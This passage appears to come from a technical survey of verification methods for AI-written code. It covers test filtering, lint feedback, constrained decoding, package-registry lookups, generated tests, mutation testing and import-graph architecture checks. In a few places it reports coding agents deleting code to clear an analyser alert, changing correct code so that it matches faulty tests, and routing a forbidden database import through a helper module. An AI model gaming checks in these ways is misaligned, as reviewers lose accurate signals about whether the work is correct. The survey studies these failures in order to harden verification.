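The two results are consistent only if the second figure is the share of surviving programs that are faulty. If at most 10% of candidates survive, no more than about a tenth of the faulty ones can have passed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates pass ten tests, 28 of those 50 are faulty, and the other 22 are the only correct candidates. The false-accept rate is then 28/978, or about 3%, but only 44% of accepted programs are correct because so few candidates were correct to begin with.

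The choice of tests made little difference. With a single test, the rate varied by only about three percentage points between random choices, because wrong programs from these models tend to fail on many inputs rather than on a few edge cases. Orlanski and colleagues suggest running a small random subset first and then the full suite on the programs that pass, but they leave this for future work. If 7% of programs pass ten tests and each of those then takes the average time in the full suite, a rough estimate from their figures is that the sequence handles about 31 programs a second, ten times the speed of the full suite alone, with the same final verdicts. The gain would be smaller if the programs that pass take longer than average to test.

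These results may not carry over to current models. The generators had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and a stronger model writes fewer programs that fail everywhere. Even with the 7-billion-parameter model, ten tests rejected only 19% of the programs on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP, where the problems are easier. All the programs were single files, so the experiment leaves out faults that span several files and the time needed to install a project before testing it. The study also counts a faulty program as correct if it passes the full test suite, so the real share of faulty picks is probably somewhat higher.

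### Lint checks in the editing loop

A coding agent can use a lint error to correct its work instead of throwing the program away. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built a lint check into their agent's file-editing command. If an edit introduced a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the command discarded the edit and showed the agent the error, along with the code before and after the edit.

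They tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. The agent solved 18.0% of the tasks with the lint check, 15.0% without it, and 10.3% without any special edit command. The difference with and without the lint check is nine tasks, which could be due to chance. Their logs are better evidence that the check was useful at the time. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs contained at least one failed edit, and failed edits tended to follow one another. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

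Newer agent software often gets error reports from a language server, a background program that supplies code editors with type errors and the locations of definitions. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a system that collects these errors after each relevant change. The system ranks them, removes duplicates and limits how many it passes to the model, so that one badly broken file can't fill the model's input.

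It is less clear how much the type errors themselves help. *SWE-Master* (2026) gave MiniMax-M2.1 access to a language server, and the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, rose from 68.4% to 70.4%. The average run also fell from 82 turns to 77. But the paper attributes the improvement to the language server helping the agent find the right place in the code more directly, which is separate from reporting errors.

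### Lint feedback and correctness

Lint feedback removes lint alerts, but the evidence that it makes code more correct is much weaker. In *LintEval* (2026), models revised files in response to a linter's reports. Three rounds of feedback cleared more alerts for all three models tested, but the share of revisions that passed the tests fell slightly. Each revision can break working code, and a linter can't detect that a function now returns the wrong amount.

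Giving a model the rules in advance also makes its code less likely to pass tests. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 30 coding rules that a program can check, such as limits on line length and on the number of branches in a function. Many of them came from the linter Ruff. The study added five rules to each task and tested 31 models. The share of first attempts that passed the tests fell on average by about 6% of its original value. When the models wrote the code first and then applied the rules one at a time, the share fell by 9.3% on a benchmark of everyday programming tasks.

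The effect on correctness varied a lot between models and tasks. With all five rules in the prompt, Claude 4 Opus did about 2% better than without them on everyday tasks and 9% worse on contest problems. The average loss is probably larger than an ordinary linter configuration would cause, because the researchers had removed rules that a model followed easily with no loss of correctness.

Feedback from static checks has worked best for security. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, by Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), reported that a loop with Pylint and the security scanner Bandit improved code quality beyond functional correctness. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested another form of feedback on a current model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. When the analyser raised an alert, the system rolled back the generation and added the finding to the prompt. The share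 of programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. The best repair loop reached 66.2% but used more than five times as many tokens.

The same study found that, on another benchmark, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. When an alert contradicted the task, the models tended to follow the alert and break the program. A false reject in a repair loop can therefore turn correct code into faulty code that passes the check.

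An agent can also clear an alert by deleting the code that caused it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports such repairs after feedback from an architecture checker. Tests can catch the deletion if they cover the deleted feature and run after the repair. *LLMLOOP* (2026) describes a loop that fixes compilation errors first, then failures in the supplied tests, and then problems found by static analysis. A loop with that order should run the supplied tests again after the last static analysis fix.

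### Moving the check into generation

A language model writes code one token (a short piece of text) at a time, so a system can also check the code while the model is writing it. In constrained decoding, a checker tests whether the text so far, including each token the model proposes, could still become a valid program. If it couldn't, the system rejects the token and tries another. A checker that used the programming language's grammar would have prevented the model from finishing candidate A, the refund function with the missing bracket.

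In some languages, a grammar removes only a small part of the errors. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about 94% of compilation errors in model-written TypeScript are type errors and only 6% are syntax errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) therefore added a type checker that works on unfinished TypeScript programs. The paper reports that this more than halved compilation errors and increased the number of correct programs.

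Biagiola and colleagues retested the second claim with the same method and six models, and got the opposite result. On the TypeScript version of HumanEval, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters solved 82.3% of the problems when it wrote freely and 72.3% under the type constraint. Free generation did better in all but two comparisons, and in those two the difference wasn't statistically significant. Runs that hit the time or token limit explain at most 3.5 of the 10 percentage points that Qwen lost.

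The main cause was false rejects. The checker supports only part of TypeScript and can't handle, for example, a call to a function defined later in the file. A small model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of them.

In one of their examples, a model had started to write a call to `isPalindrome`, a helper function that belonged later in the file. The checker blocked the name after `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program had correct types but gave wrong answers. A false reject of finished code discards one candidate, but a false reject during generation can change what the model writes without leaving any sign in the final code.

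Biagiola and colleagues tested constrained decoding on TOML, a simple format for configuration files, to see whether it works when the checker never rejects valid output. They used a complete grammar and counted the outputs that matched the reference exactly.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | Grammar that forbids a space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
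| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80 billion | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a great deal but didn't help the largest, because it almost never made a syntax error. Forbidding one optional space, which doesn't affect the file's meaning, reduced the largest model's score to nearly zero because most of its runs hit the time limit. For a strong model, running an ordinary parser at the end looks safer.

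Some rules also can't be checked until the output is complete. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, by Ma, Lai and colleagues, deals with formal models of engineering systems rather than program code. Its method enforces structure and permitted values during generation, then checks the finished model against rules that depend on several elements at once. In an experiment with railway models, 23 of 72 runs met every requirement after generation, and 51 did after repair with the validator's feedback.

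### Invented packages and registry lookups

Package names suit constrained decoding better than types do, because a complete list of valid names exists. For this reason, *PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names during decoding. The more common method is a registry lookup after generation. The pipeline extracts the names from import statements and install commands, looks up each one in the public index, and rejects the code if any is missing. This would stop candidate B, which uses an invented package for rounding money.

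Some models now invent fewer packages than earlier ones did. In 2024, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov found that DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now does about as well as its commercial competitors, at 4.8%. All five models in that study did worse in Python (4.4–6.0%) than in JavaScript (1.7–2.9%). The models also had 104 non-existent names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of all five.

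One of the two main reasons lookups produce false rejects is that standard-library modules, such as Python's `json`, come with the language and need not appear in the package registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting such modules as hallucinated packages had inflated measured hallucination rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Checking names against a list of standard modules as well solves this problem.

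The other reason, which is harder to deal with, is that the name in a Python import statement often differs from the name of the package that provides it. For example, `import yaml` needs the package PyYAML, and `import cv2` needs opencv-python. Churilov's earlier figures contained errors caused by this mismatch. A new version of the study corrected them, along with some smaller errors, and every model's rate dropped by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 189 of the 296 mentions that no longer counted as inventions were correct imports of real packages.

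Churilov's new procedure also avoids counting network faults as model errors. A package name counts as absent only if two separate lookups both fail to find it, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. A timeout or server error counts as "unknown". Most pipelines can't wait twelve hours, but they can treat a timeout differently from a missing package.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, handle import names that differ from package names with a table of 24 pairs, such as `yaml` and PyYAML. Their detector uses the table only when PyPI has no package under the imported name. If it checked the table first, an attacker could register a package called `cv2` and the detector would accept it. When PyPI does have the name, a classifier evaluates the package, mostly by its number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub.

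That order probably caused some false rejects in their trial. Of the 179 flagged names, 90 did exist on PyPI, and Raj and Sahu describe these as squatters or low-quality lookalikes. But 54 of the 90 flags concern six names, including `pil`, `faiss` and `skimage`, which are also the correct import names of well-known packages. Code that uses the image library Pillow has to import it as `PIL`. Because PyPI also has a package named `pil`, the detector never checks its table.

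A registry lookup wrongly accepts an invented package name if someone has since registered it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) found two such packages, both less than six months old and with no author listed. All six models in the study used one of them, and four used the other, though the prompts had asked for these libraries by name. A lookup passed both. The study doesn't show that either package was malicious, but a lookup couldn't have detected it if they were.

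One remedy is to compare dates. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ends, since the model can't have learned about it. This rule would also reject a real new package that an agent had found in current documentation. A team can instead check imports against its own list of approved dependencies. The shop's list would reject candidate B whether or not anyone had registered the package name, but a developer would have to approve each new package the code needs.

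## Experiments on generated tests

Most of the gain in the experiments by Orlanski and colleagues came from tests supplied with the benchmarks. A team that asks an agent for a new function usually has no such tests, so a model often writes them as well as the code. How useful these generated tests are depends mostly on where their expected outputs come from.

### Where the expected output comes from

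Test inputs are easier to generate than expected outputs. A model can take inputs from the description, choose them to reach each branch of the code, or write a script that produces thousands at random. A poor input only makes a test useless, but a wrong expected output makes the test reject correct code and perhaps accept faulty code.

| Source of the expected output | How it works | How it can go wrong for the refund function |
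|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | The model works out the answer from the description | It misreads the limit and expects two refunds of 60% to succeed |
| The code's current behaviour | A tool runs the code and records the output | It runs candidate D and records 122 cents as correct |
| A reference solution | A trusted version of the function computes the answer | The shop has no trusted version yet, and one would also fix details that the description leaves open |
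| A property | The test checks a rule that should hold for every input | "No refund exceeds the payment" is true of E, and "a refund of 0% must fail" is a rule nobody asked for |

The second source suits regression tests, which detect later changes in behaviour, but it cannot reveal a fault already in the code. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop use this source, and language models tend to do the same even when asked to test the intended behaviour.

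Tests that check nothing are a smaller problem. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests written by Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Only 0.06% contained an assertion that is always true, and 7.2% had no assertion. The rest did check something, though not necessarily for the right answer.

### Choosing code by agreement

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses generated tests without knowing which are right. A model writes many solutions and, separately, many tests. CodeT runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. A group of $s$ solutions that pass $t$ tests scores $s \times t$, and CodeT returns a solution from the highest-scoring group.

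Here is the method applied to six new versions of the refund function and four generated tests.

| Solutions | 25% of 4.90 is 1.23 | 120% fails | 60% twice: second fails | 60% twice: both succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that count earlier refunds | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Two that ignore earlier refunds, like E | pass | pass | fail | pass | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| One that counts them but rounds like D | fail | pass | pass | fail | 1 × 2 = 2 |

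The last two tests contradict each other because the model read the limit in two ways. The correct group scores highest because more solutions share its reading. But if one of its three solutions had ignored earlier refunds, the correct group would have scored 6 and the misreading group 9, and CodeT would have returned a function that loses the shop money.

This happened on a HumanEval problem about sorting an array, where the sort order depended on whether "sum(first index value, last index value)" was odd or even. Three solutions correctly added the first and last values and passed 158 tests, for a score of 474 (3 × 158). Four solutions mistakenly added up the whole array and passed only 138 tests, but they won with a score of 552 (4 × 138).

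CodeT assumes that the model draws solutions and tests independently and that wrong solutions rarely agree with each other. These assumptions held well enough for CodeT to raise the share of HumanEval problems solved by code-davinci-002, a strong model at the time, from 47.0% to 65.8%. But with a weaker model, CodeT failed to rank an available correct solution first on 53 of the 164 problems. Chen and colleagues blamed about 80% of these failures on the model misunderstanding the problem description.

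*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to filter both tests and code. If most solutions shared a misreading of the task, this filter could discard the correct tests.

### Tests written before and after the code

CodeT's prompt for writing tests contains no solution. But coding agents often write the function first and the tests later in the same session, so the model has its own code in its input when it writes the tests.

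Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models wrote ten solutions for each task in three sets of Python problems. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong outputs, dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and took the hardest remaining fault for each task. A generated test suite counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution.

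Test suites that a model wrote from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults. Suites that the model wrote after the faulty code in the same conversation detected about 14%. All five models did worse in the second case, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to find.

Tests written from the description alone detected more faults than tests written with the code in the prompt, probably because their expected outputs were more often right. The choice of inputs doesn't explain the difference, since tests written from the description alone were often less likely to use an input on which the faulty and correct code behaved differently. Once the code was in the prompt, adding the description improved detection by only 1.9 points on average, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason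 step by step or check their own tests didn't close the gap. On one benchmark, even deliberately vague descriptions without the code gave better results than the full description with it.

A pipeline can avoid this bias by generating tests in a fresh session that contains only the description. If it needs existing code to find good inputs, it can choose the inputs and write the expected outputs in separate steps. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) kept a test's input and had a model write the expected output from the description. Neither method would reliably catch candidate E, because its misreading came from the description.

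*FeatureArc* (2026) shows that a pass on an agent's own tests can be weak evidence that its finished code is correct. Its agents build software in stages, and hidden tests check each stage. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' tests passed for about 77% of correct stages and 70% of faulty ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that the code was correct by only about 1.1. This figure understates the total benefit of testing, because it doesn't count faults that the agents found and fixed while working.

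More thorough tests would not solve the whole problem. In 239 stages, the code passed the agent's tests, which covered every criterion in the specification, but failed the hidden tests, even though no faults remained from earlier stages. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures.

### Giving the test writer the rules

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) kept the code fixed and varied the information given to the test writer. Two Claude models wrote small Python functions from short tickets that left out some edge cases, and 30 of the 48 drafts were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for the drafts, working out the expected outputs without using the code.

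| What the test writer received | Faulty drafts detected |
|---|---|
| The ticket | 0 of 30 |
| The ticket, with twice as many tests to write | 3 of 30 |
| The ticket and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The ticket and an instruction to check general properties on random inputs | 28 of 30 |
| The ticket and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The ticket and the full rules, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

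Writing down the rules improved detection a lot, whereas writing more tests from the same ticket hardly improved it. But the comparison favors the last two test writers, because only they had seen the rules that the hidden tests enforced, and those hidden tests decided which drafts were faulty. The model that wrote the code hadn't seen the rules. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, detection fell from 30 to 6. On eight tasks with well-specified algorithms, 45 valid submissions contained no faults.

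For the shop, this suggests replacing the sentence about the limit with "the total of all refunds must not exceed the payment", which would probably correct both the function and the test.

Without the rules, test writers also invented requirements. On three further tasks, tests written from the edge-case instruction wrongly failed correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did. One task was to turn positive numbers into Excel column names. In all three runs, the test writer without the rules wrote a test that required an error for 0, but the reference solution returns an empty string. Two of the fifteen sets of property checks also wrongly rejected the reference solution, because it accepted "IIII" as a Roman numeral, which the rules allowed.

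Another task was to format a length of time, leaving out units that are zero. Tests written without that rule required "1h 0m 0s" where the right answer was "1h", and the repair loop changed the code to match the tests.

### How often generated tests reject correct code

False rejects accumulate across the tests in a suite, as they do across the gates in a pipeline. If each of twenty tests has an independent 95% chance of being right, the suite accepts correct code only 36% of the time.

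*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model write test suites for HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. Of the 164 suites, 34 accepted the reference solution, 115 rejected it because of a wrong expected result, and 15 crashed.

Stronger models also make this mistake on larger tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone. It ran the suites on a correct human implementation and on wrong implementations of the same request, in repositories where the model that wrote the suite had also written a wrong implementation.

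| Model | Suites that passed the correct version | Suites that failed a wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

Fable 5 had the fewest false rejects, but its test suites rejected wrong versions only 13% of the time. This could be because its code and tests shared misreadings. The estimate is rough (95% interval: 1% to 29%) because Fable 5 had produced wrong versions in only seven repositories.

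The right response to a false reject depends on its cause. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) separates false rejects caused by a faulty test from those caused by an ambiguous or misleading specification. A faulty test may misread the specification, demand an incidental value or depend on timing. The fix is to change the test in the first case and the specification in the second. The paper also sets aside failures in the test environment, such as a missing network connection, because they are not evidence about the test or the specification.

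### Correct expected outputs, but weak inputs

Using a reference solution to compute expected outputs prevents most errors in them, but a test suite can still miss faults if its inputs are weak. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, uses a model to generate inputs and a correct solution to compute the outputs. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

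To study the cause, the researchers collected 1,840 contest problems, averaging 37 incorrect human submissions each. They measured the share of incorrect submissions that a test suite rejects, and the share of problems on which it rejects all of them. When models wrote complete tests, including expected outputs, many were invalid. Even with 50 tests per problem, the suites often rejected fewer than 60% of the incorrect submissions, and they rejected all of them on fewer than 10% of problems.

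Random inputs with a reference solution did better, but the detection rate levelled off well below 100%. Ma and colleagues explain this with the same formula for an effective number that applies to correlated judges. If each test detects a fault with probability $p$ and the average correlation between tests is $\rho$, the detection rate approaches about

$$1 - (1-p)^{1/\rho}$$

as the number of tests grows. With $p = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, for example, the limit is 89%, however many tests the system adds.

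Test suites built from model output also missed many human-written faults, which tended to vary more than model-written ones. Missing human-written faults matters less for a pipeline that checks only model-written code, but LeetCode's results show that such suites miss many model-written faults too.

The proposed remedy, SAGA, gives a model up-to-date human submissions for each problem: ten correct solutions, along with incorrect submissions and the same users' later corrections. The model studies these and writes scripts that produce inputs likely to expose similar mistakes. The reference solution then computes the outputs.

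On 270 recent problems, with 50 tests for each, SAGA rejected 90.6% of incorrect submissions, compared with 81.1% for random inputs. It rejected every incorrect submission on 32.6% of problems, compared with 16.7% for random inputs, so at least one known incorrect submission still passed on about two-thirds of the problems. The method also needs existing human attempts at the problem, which a team rarely has for a new feature.

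### Line coverage and mutation testing

Without a collection of known faults, a team needs another way to measure how strong a suite is. Line coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests, is easy to measure but shows only that the code ran. Suppose the shop now has a correct refund function:

```
def refund(payment, percent):
    amount = round_half_up(payment.cents * percent / 100)
    if payment.refunded + amount > payment.cents:
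        raise RefundTooLarge
    payment.refunded += amount
    return amount
```

One test checks that a quarter of 4.90 is 1.23, and another checks that a refund of 120% fails. Together they give 100% line coverage.

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects changes to the code. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on each copy. A changed copy, or mutant, is "killed" if at least one test fails and "survives" otherwise. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

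| Change | Result | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| `/ 100` becomes `/ 101` | killed | The first test gets 121 cents |
| `>` becomes `>=` | survives | Customers can no longer get a full refund |
| `payment.refunded + amount` becomes `amount` | survives | The function ignores earlier refunds, like E |

Each surviving mutant points to a missing test. A test that makes two refunds of 60% each and expects the second to fail would kill the last mutant.

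Line coverage can be a poor measure of how well tests detect faults. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, it averaged 95–99% whether the models wrote tests from the description alone or after the faulty code, although the tests written from the description alone detected far more faults. Coverage is nevertheless a common filter for generated tests, including at Meta. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* warns that a filter based on passing and coverage favours tests that record faulty behaviour, because they pass on the faulty code and cover it.

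Mutation testing requires many test runs, and some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. Because the mutants are made from the existing code, a suite could also kill every mutant of candidate E even if its tests encode the wrong limit on refunds.

### Searching for gaps in real test suites

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of mutation testing to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its tool, PROBE, changes the correct patch for each task in small ways that alter its behaviour, then runs the project's tests. Some changes come from 32 fixed operators, such as replacing a condition with `False`. Others come from GPT-5-mini, which receives the existing tests and writes plausible faulty versions that are likely to pass them.

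At least one faulty version survived on 385 tasks (77%). The fixed operators produced survivors on 50 tasks, and GPT-5-mini produced them on 380. So the 77% measures how often a model that has read the tests can find a gap in them, and an ordinary faulty patch will get through much less often. In a sample of 77 tasks with survivors, the most common reason was that the tests covered too few inputs (56%), followed by tests that skipped some of the paths the patch had changed (19%).

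PROBE then has the model write tests to close these gaps. It keeps a test only if the test passes on the correct patch and fails on at least one survivor. The test must also pass on rewrites of the correct patch that behave the same way, which removes tests tied to one implementation. A model screens out any remaining tests that depend on implementation details.

Li and colleagues ran 1,014 generated tests, covering 211 tasks, on patches from ten leading agents. The share of tasks each agent solved fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points, with the top two agents dropping from 79.2% to 75.0%. In a manual check of 66 newly rejected patches, at most one appeared to be a valid alternative solution.

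One rejected patch changed the function that escapes special characters in text in Django, a Python web framework. The patch did not update a second function, which turns web addresses into links and relied on the old format. The original test checked only the first function. PROBE's test ran both and detected the broken link.

### Telling correct patches from incorrect ones

PROBE writes its tests using the correct patch, which an agent working on a new issue doesn't have. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' test suites distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. The benchmark contains 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches that coding agents produced. On average, each task has 45 correct patches and 89 incorrect ones, according to the official tests.

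An agent writes one test suite per task. The benchmark checks whether the suite fails on the original code and passes on the reference patch, then runs it on all the other patches. The last column gives the share of tasks on which the suite gave the correct result for the original code and every patch.

| Model | Recognised the reference fix | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right |
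|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.8% | 85.4% | 53.6% | 3.7% |

The last column is a strict measure, since one wrong verdict among about 134 patches fails a task. The researchers had also removed tasks that most test writers found easy. The middle columns are more informative for a pipeline. If half of the candidate patches were correct, about 81% of the patches that passed GPT-5.6 Sol's suites would be correct, compared with about 83% for Opus 5's suites. Opus 5's suites would also block far fewer correct patches.

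Some of the errors may reflect unclear requirements. One issue in Caddy, a web server, concerned a setting for several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted an incorrect patch. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The issue did not mention either requirement.

Lu and colleagues also used these measures to choose training examples for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. Adding the selected test-writing examples to the repair examples raised the model's rejection of incorrect patches from 20.8% to 72.1% and its acceptance of correct ones from 25.3% to 51.6%. The model also became better at repairing code, solving 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks instead of 67.5%.

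### The same model or a different one

Models from the same family tend to make similar errors, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) also argues, so using a different model to write the tests might reduce shared misreadings. But the experiments mostly don't separate the benefit of a different test writer from that of a better one.

In CodeT, tests from code-davinci-002 improved the results of all four weaker models. CodeGen solved 47.7% of HumanEval problems with these tests, up from 36.7% with its own, while code-cushman-001 gained only 2.6 points. Since code-davinci-002 was the strongest model, the gains may have come entirely from better tests.

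Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, used mutation testing to compare how well two models strengthen test suites. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five initial test suites for each of four Python programs. Then either Sonnet 5 or OpenAI's similarly priced GPT-5.6 Terra received the mutants that survived these suites and wrote tests to kill them. Sonnet 5 killed an average of 78% of the survivors, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rate was 18 percentage points higher.

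A single run accounts for much of that difference, and technical failures in one set-up account for some of it. In an earlier analysis, an output limit cut off the wordier model's replies, which produced nearly all of an apparently overwhelming advantage for using a different provider's model ($p = 9.5 \times 10^{-66}$). Otterson therefore treats the later result as a comparison of two particular set-ups, not as evidence that a different model is better in general. The experiment also discards tests that fail on the original code, so it cannot show whether a second model would catch a misreading like the one in E.

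## Experiments on architecture rules

Candidate C is the refund function that sits inside a web handler and queries the database directly. It refunds the right amount, so it passes any correct test of the refund, and better tests would not stop it. A static check can find its fault, which is in what it imports.

### How an import-boundary check works

Suppose the relevant part of the shop's code has four files, one of which contains C.

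| File | Layer | Imports from the shop's own code |
|---|---|---|
| `shop/handlers/orders.py` | handlers | `shop.services.orders` |
| `shop/handlers/refunds.py` (candidate C) | handlers | `shop.database` |
| `shop/services/orders.py` | services | `shop.database` |
| `shop/database/__init__.py` | database | none |

The check starts by parsing each file and collecting its import statements. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that does this with the *ast* module for Python, the Tree-sitter parsing library for JavaScript and TypeScript, and text patterns for Go. The imports become a directed graph, with a node for each module and an arrow from each module to every module it imports.

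Next, the check assigns each module to a layer, usually by its directory. Agents don't all choose the same directory names, so the checker that Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) wrote for their study *Constraint Decay* treats `routes`, `handlers`, `routers` and `views` as names for the same layer.

The last step compares the arrows with the rules, in this case the earlier one that only services may import the database. A program that enforces it needs only a few lines:

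```
imports = {}                      # module -> modules it imports
for file in files("shop"):
    imports[module(file)] = parse_imports(file)

for a in imports:
    for b in imports[a]:
        if layer(b) == "database" and layer(a) not in ["services", "database"]:
            report(a, b)
```

Two of the graph's three arrows end at the database. The rule allows the one from `shop.services.orders` but not the one from `shop.handlers.refunds`, so the check rejects C and reports the forbidden import.

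An agent could respond by moving the query into a new module, `shop.helpers.money`, and importing that module from the handler. The rule above rejects this too, since it doesn't list helpers among the permitted importers. But a rule that only forbids handlers from importing the database directly would allow it.

The check finds such a detour by searching the import graph for a path from a handler to the database. The approved route through a service is also such a path, so the check first removes the services from the graph. It then starts at the handlers, follows every import and marks each module it reaches. If it reaches the database, it reports the path. The search visits each module and import at most once, so it is fast even on a large codebase.

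The same graph reveals cycles, in which modules depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the refund service imports the notification service to email the customer, and the notification service imports the refund service to look up the amount. Both imports stay inside one layer, so the layer rule allows them, but a developer can't change or test either service on its own. A depth-first search follows the imports and reports a cycle when one leads back to a module already on the current path.

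### What the import graph misses

An "accept" from this check means that no import statement breaks a rule. A handler can still depend on the database, or contain logic that belongs in a service, without a forbidden import.

| Blind spot | Example in the shop | Why the check accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic import | The handler builds the name `shop.database` from two strings and loads it with `importlib` | The name exists only when the program runs |
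| Reflection | The handler imports a permitted service and uses `getattr` to take the database connection out of it | The only import is an approved one |
| Shared table | The handler opens its own connection with `sqlite3` and writes to the payments table | The handler never imports `shop.database` |
| Copied logic | The handler contains its own copy of the rounding rule | Copying code adds no import |
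| Wrong job in a permitted place | A service runs any query that a handler sends it | Every import follows the approved route |

More rules can close some of these gaps. For example, the shop could ban `importlib` and `sqlite3` in its handlers. The gaps in the last two rows are harder to close because the imports are exactly those of a well-designed program.

*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) gives some idea of how much an import graph can leave out. The study generated small Python projects of 27 to 30 modules and recorded every dependency. Import statements accounted for about 67% of the dependencies, calls between modules at run time for 17%, a configuration file that listed modules to load for 9%, and one module's output feeding another for 7%. These shares reflect the template that generated the projects, so they are not an estimate for real software.

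Six models tried to map the dependencies instead, using up to 20 actions each to explore the projects, but none found more than 18% of the run-time calls. Two of them found every link that came from the configuration file. Twenty actions were too few to open every file, so a model with a higher limit would probably do better.

### Do tests already cover design rules?

Many design rules, unlike the one C breaks, affect what a program does, so a project's tests could in principle cover them. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often patches that pass the tests also follow the project's design rules. Its benchmark, SWE-Shield, has 495 issues from six open-source projects and 1,787 design constraints. A model extracted the constraints from code review discussions, and human annotators checked that each was relevant to its issue.

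Most of these constraints are not import boundaries. One requires a locking function in Django to catch only `BlockingIOError`. Agents caught the much broader `OSError`, which can hide other faults. In another case, an agent removed duplicate database results with `distinct()` and passed all the tests. Django's developers had once merged the same fix and then reverted it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL.

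Six of the seven agents tested satisfied every applicable constraint in 35–45% of the issues they resolved. The seventh, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 53%. A patch counted as unsatisfactory even if none of its constraints turned out to apply, so these figures make violations look more common than they were. On the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the published totals imply that at least 26–29% of resolved issues broke a constraint that did apply.

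Passing the tests was only very weakly associated with compliance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 53% of the patches that passed the tests satisfied the constraints, compared with 48% of those that failed. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and found at most 0.12 for any agent.

However, SWE-Shield's checker is itself a panel of three models that vote on each constraint. Its verdicts matched those of human experts 80.8% of the time. If the mismatches were random errors, they would make a real association look about 40% weaker. The true value might then be nearer 0.2 than 0.12, which is still low. The compliance rates are less certain, because a panel that was too strict or too lenient would shift all of them.

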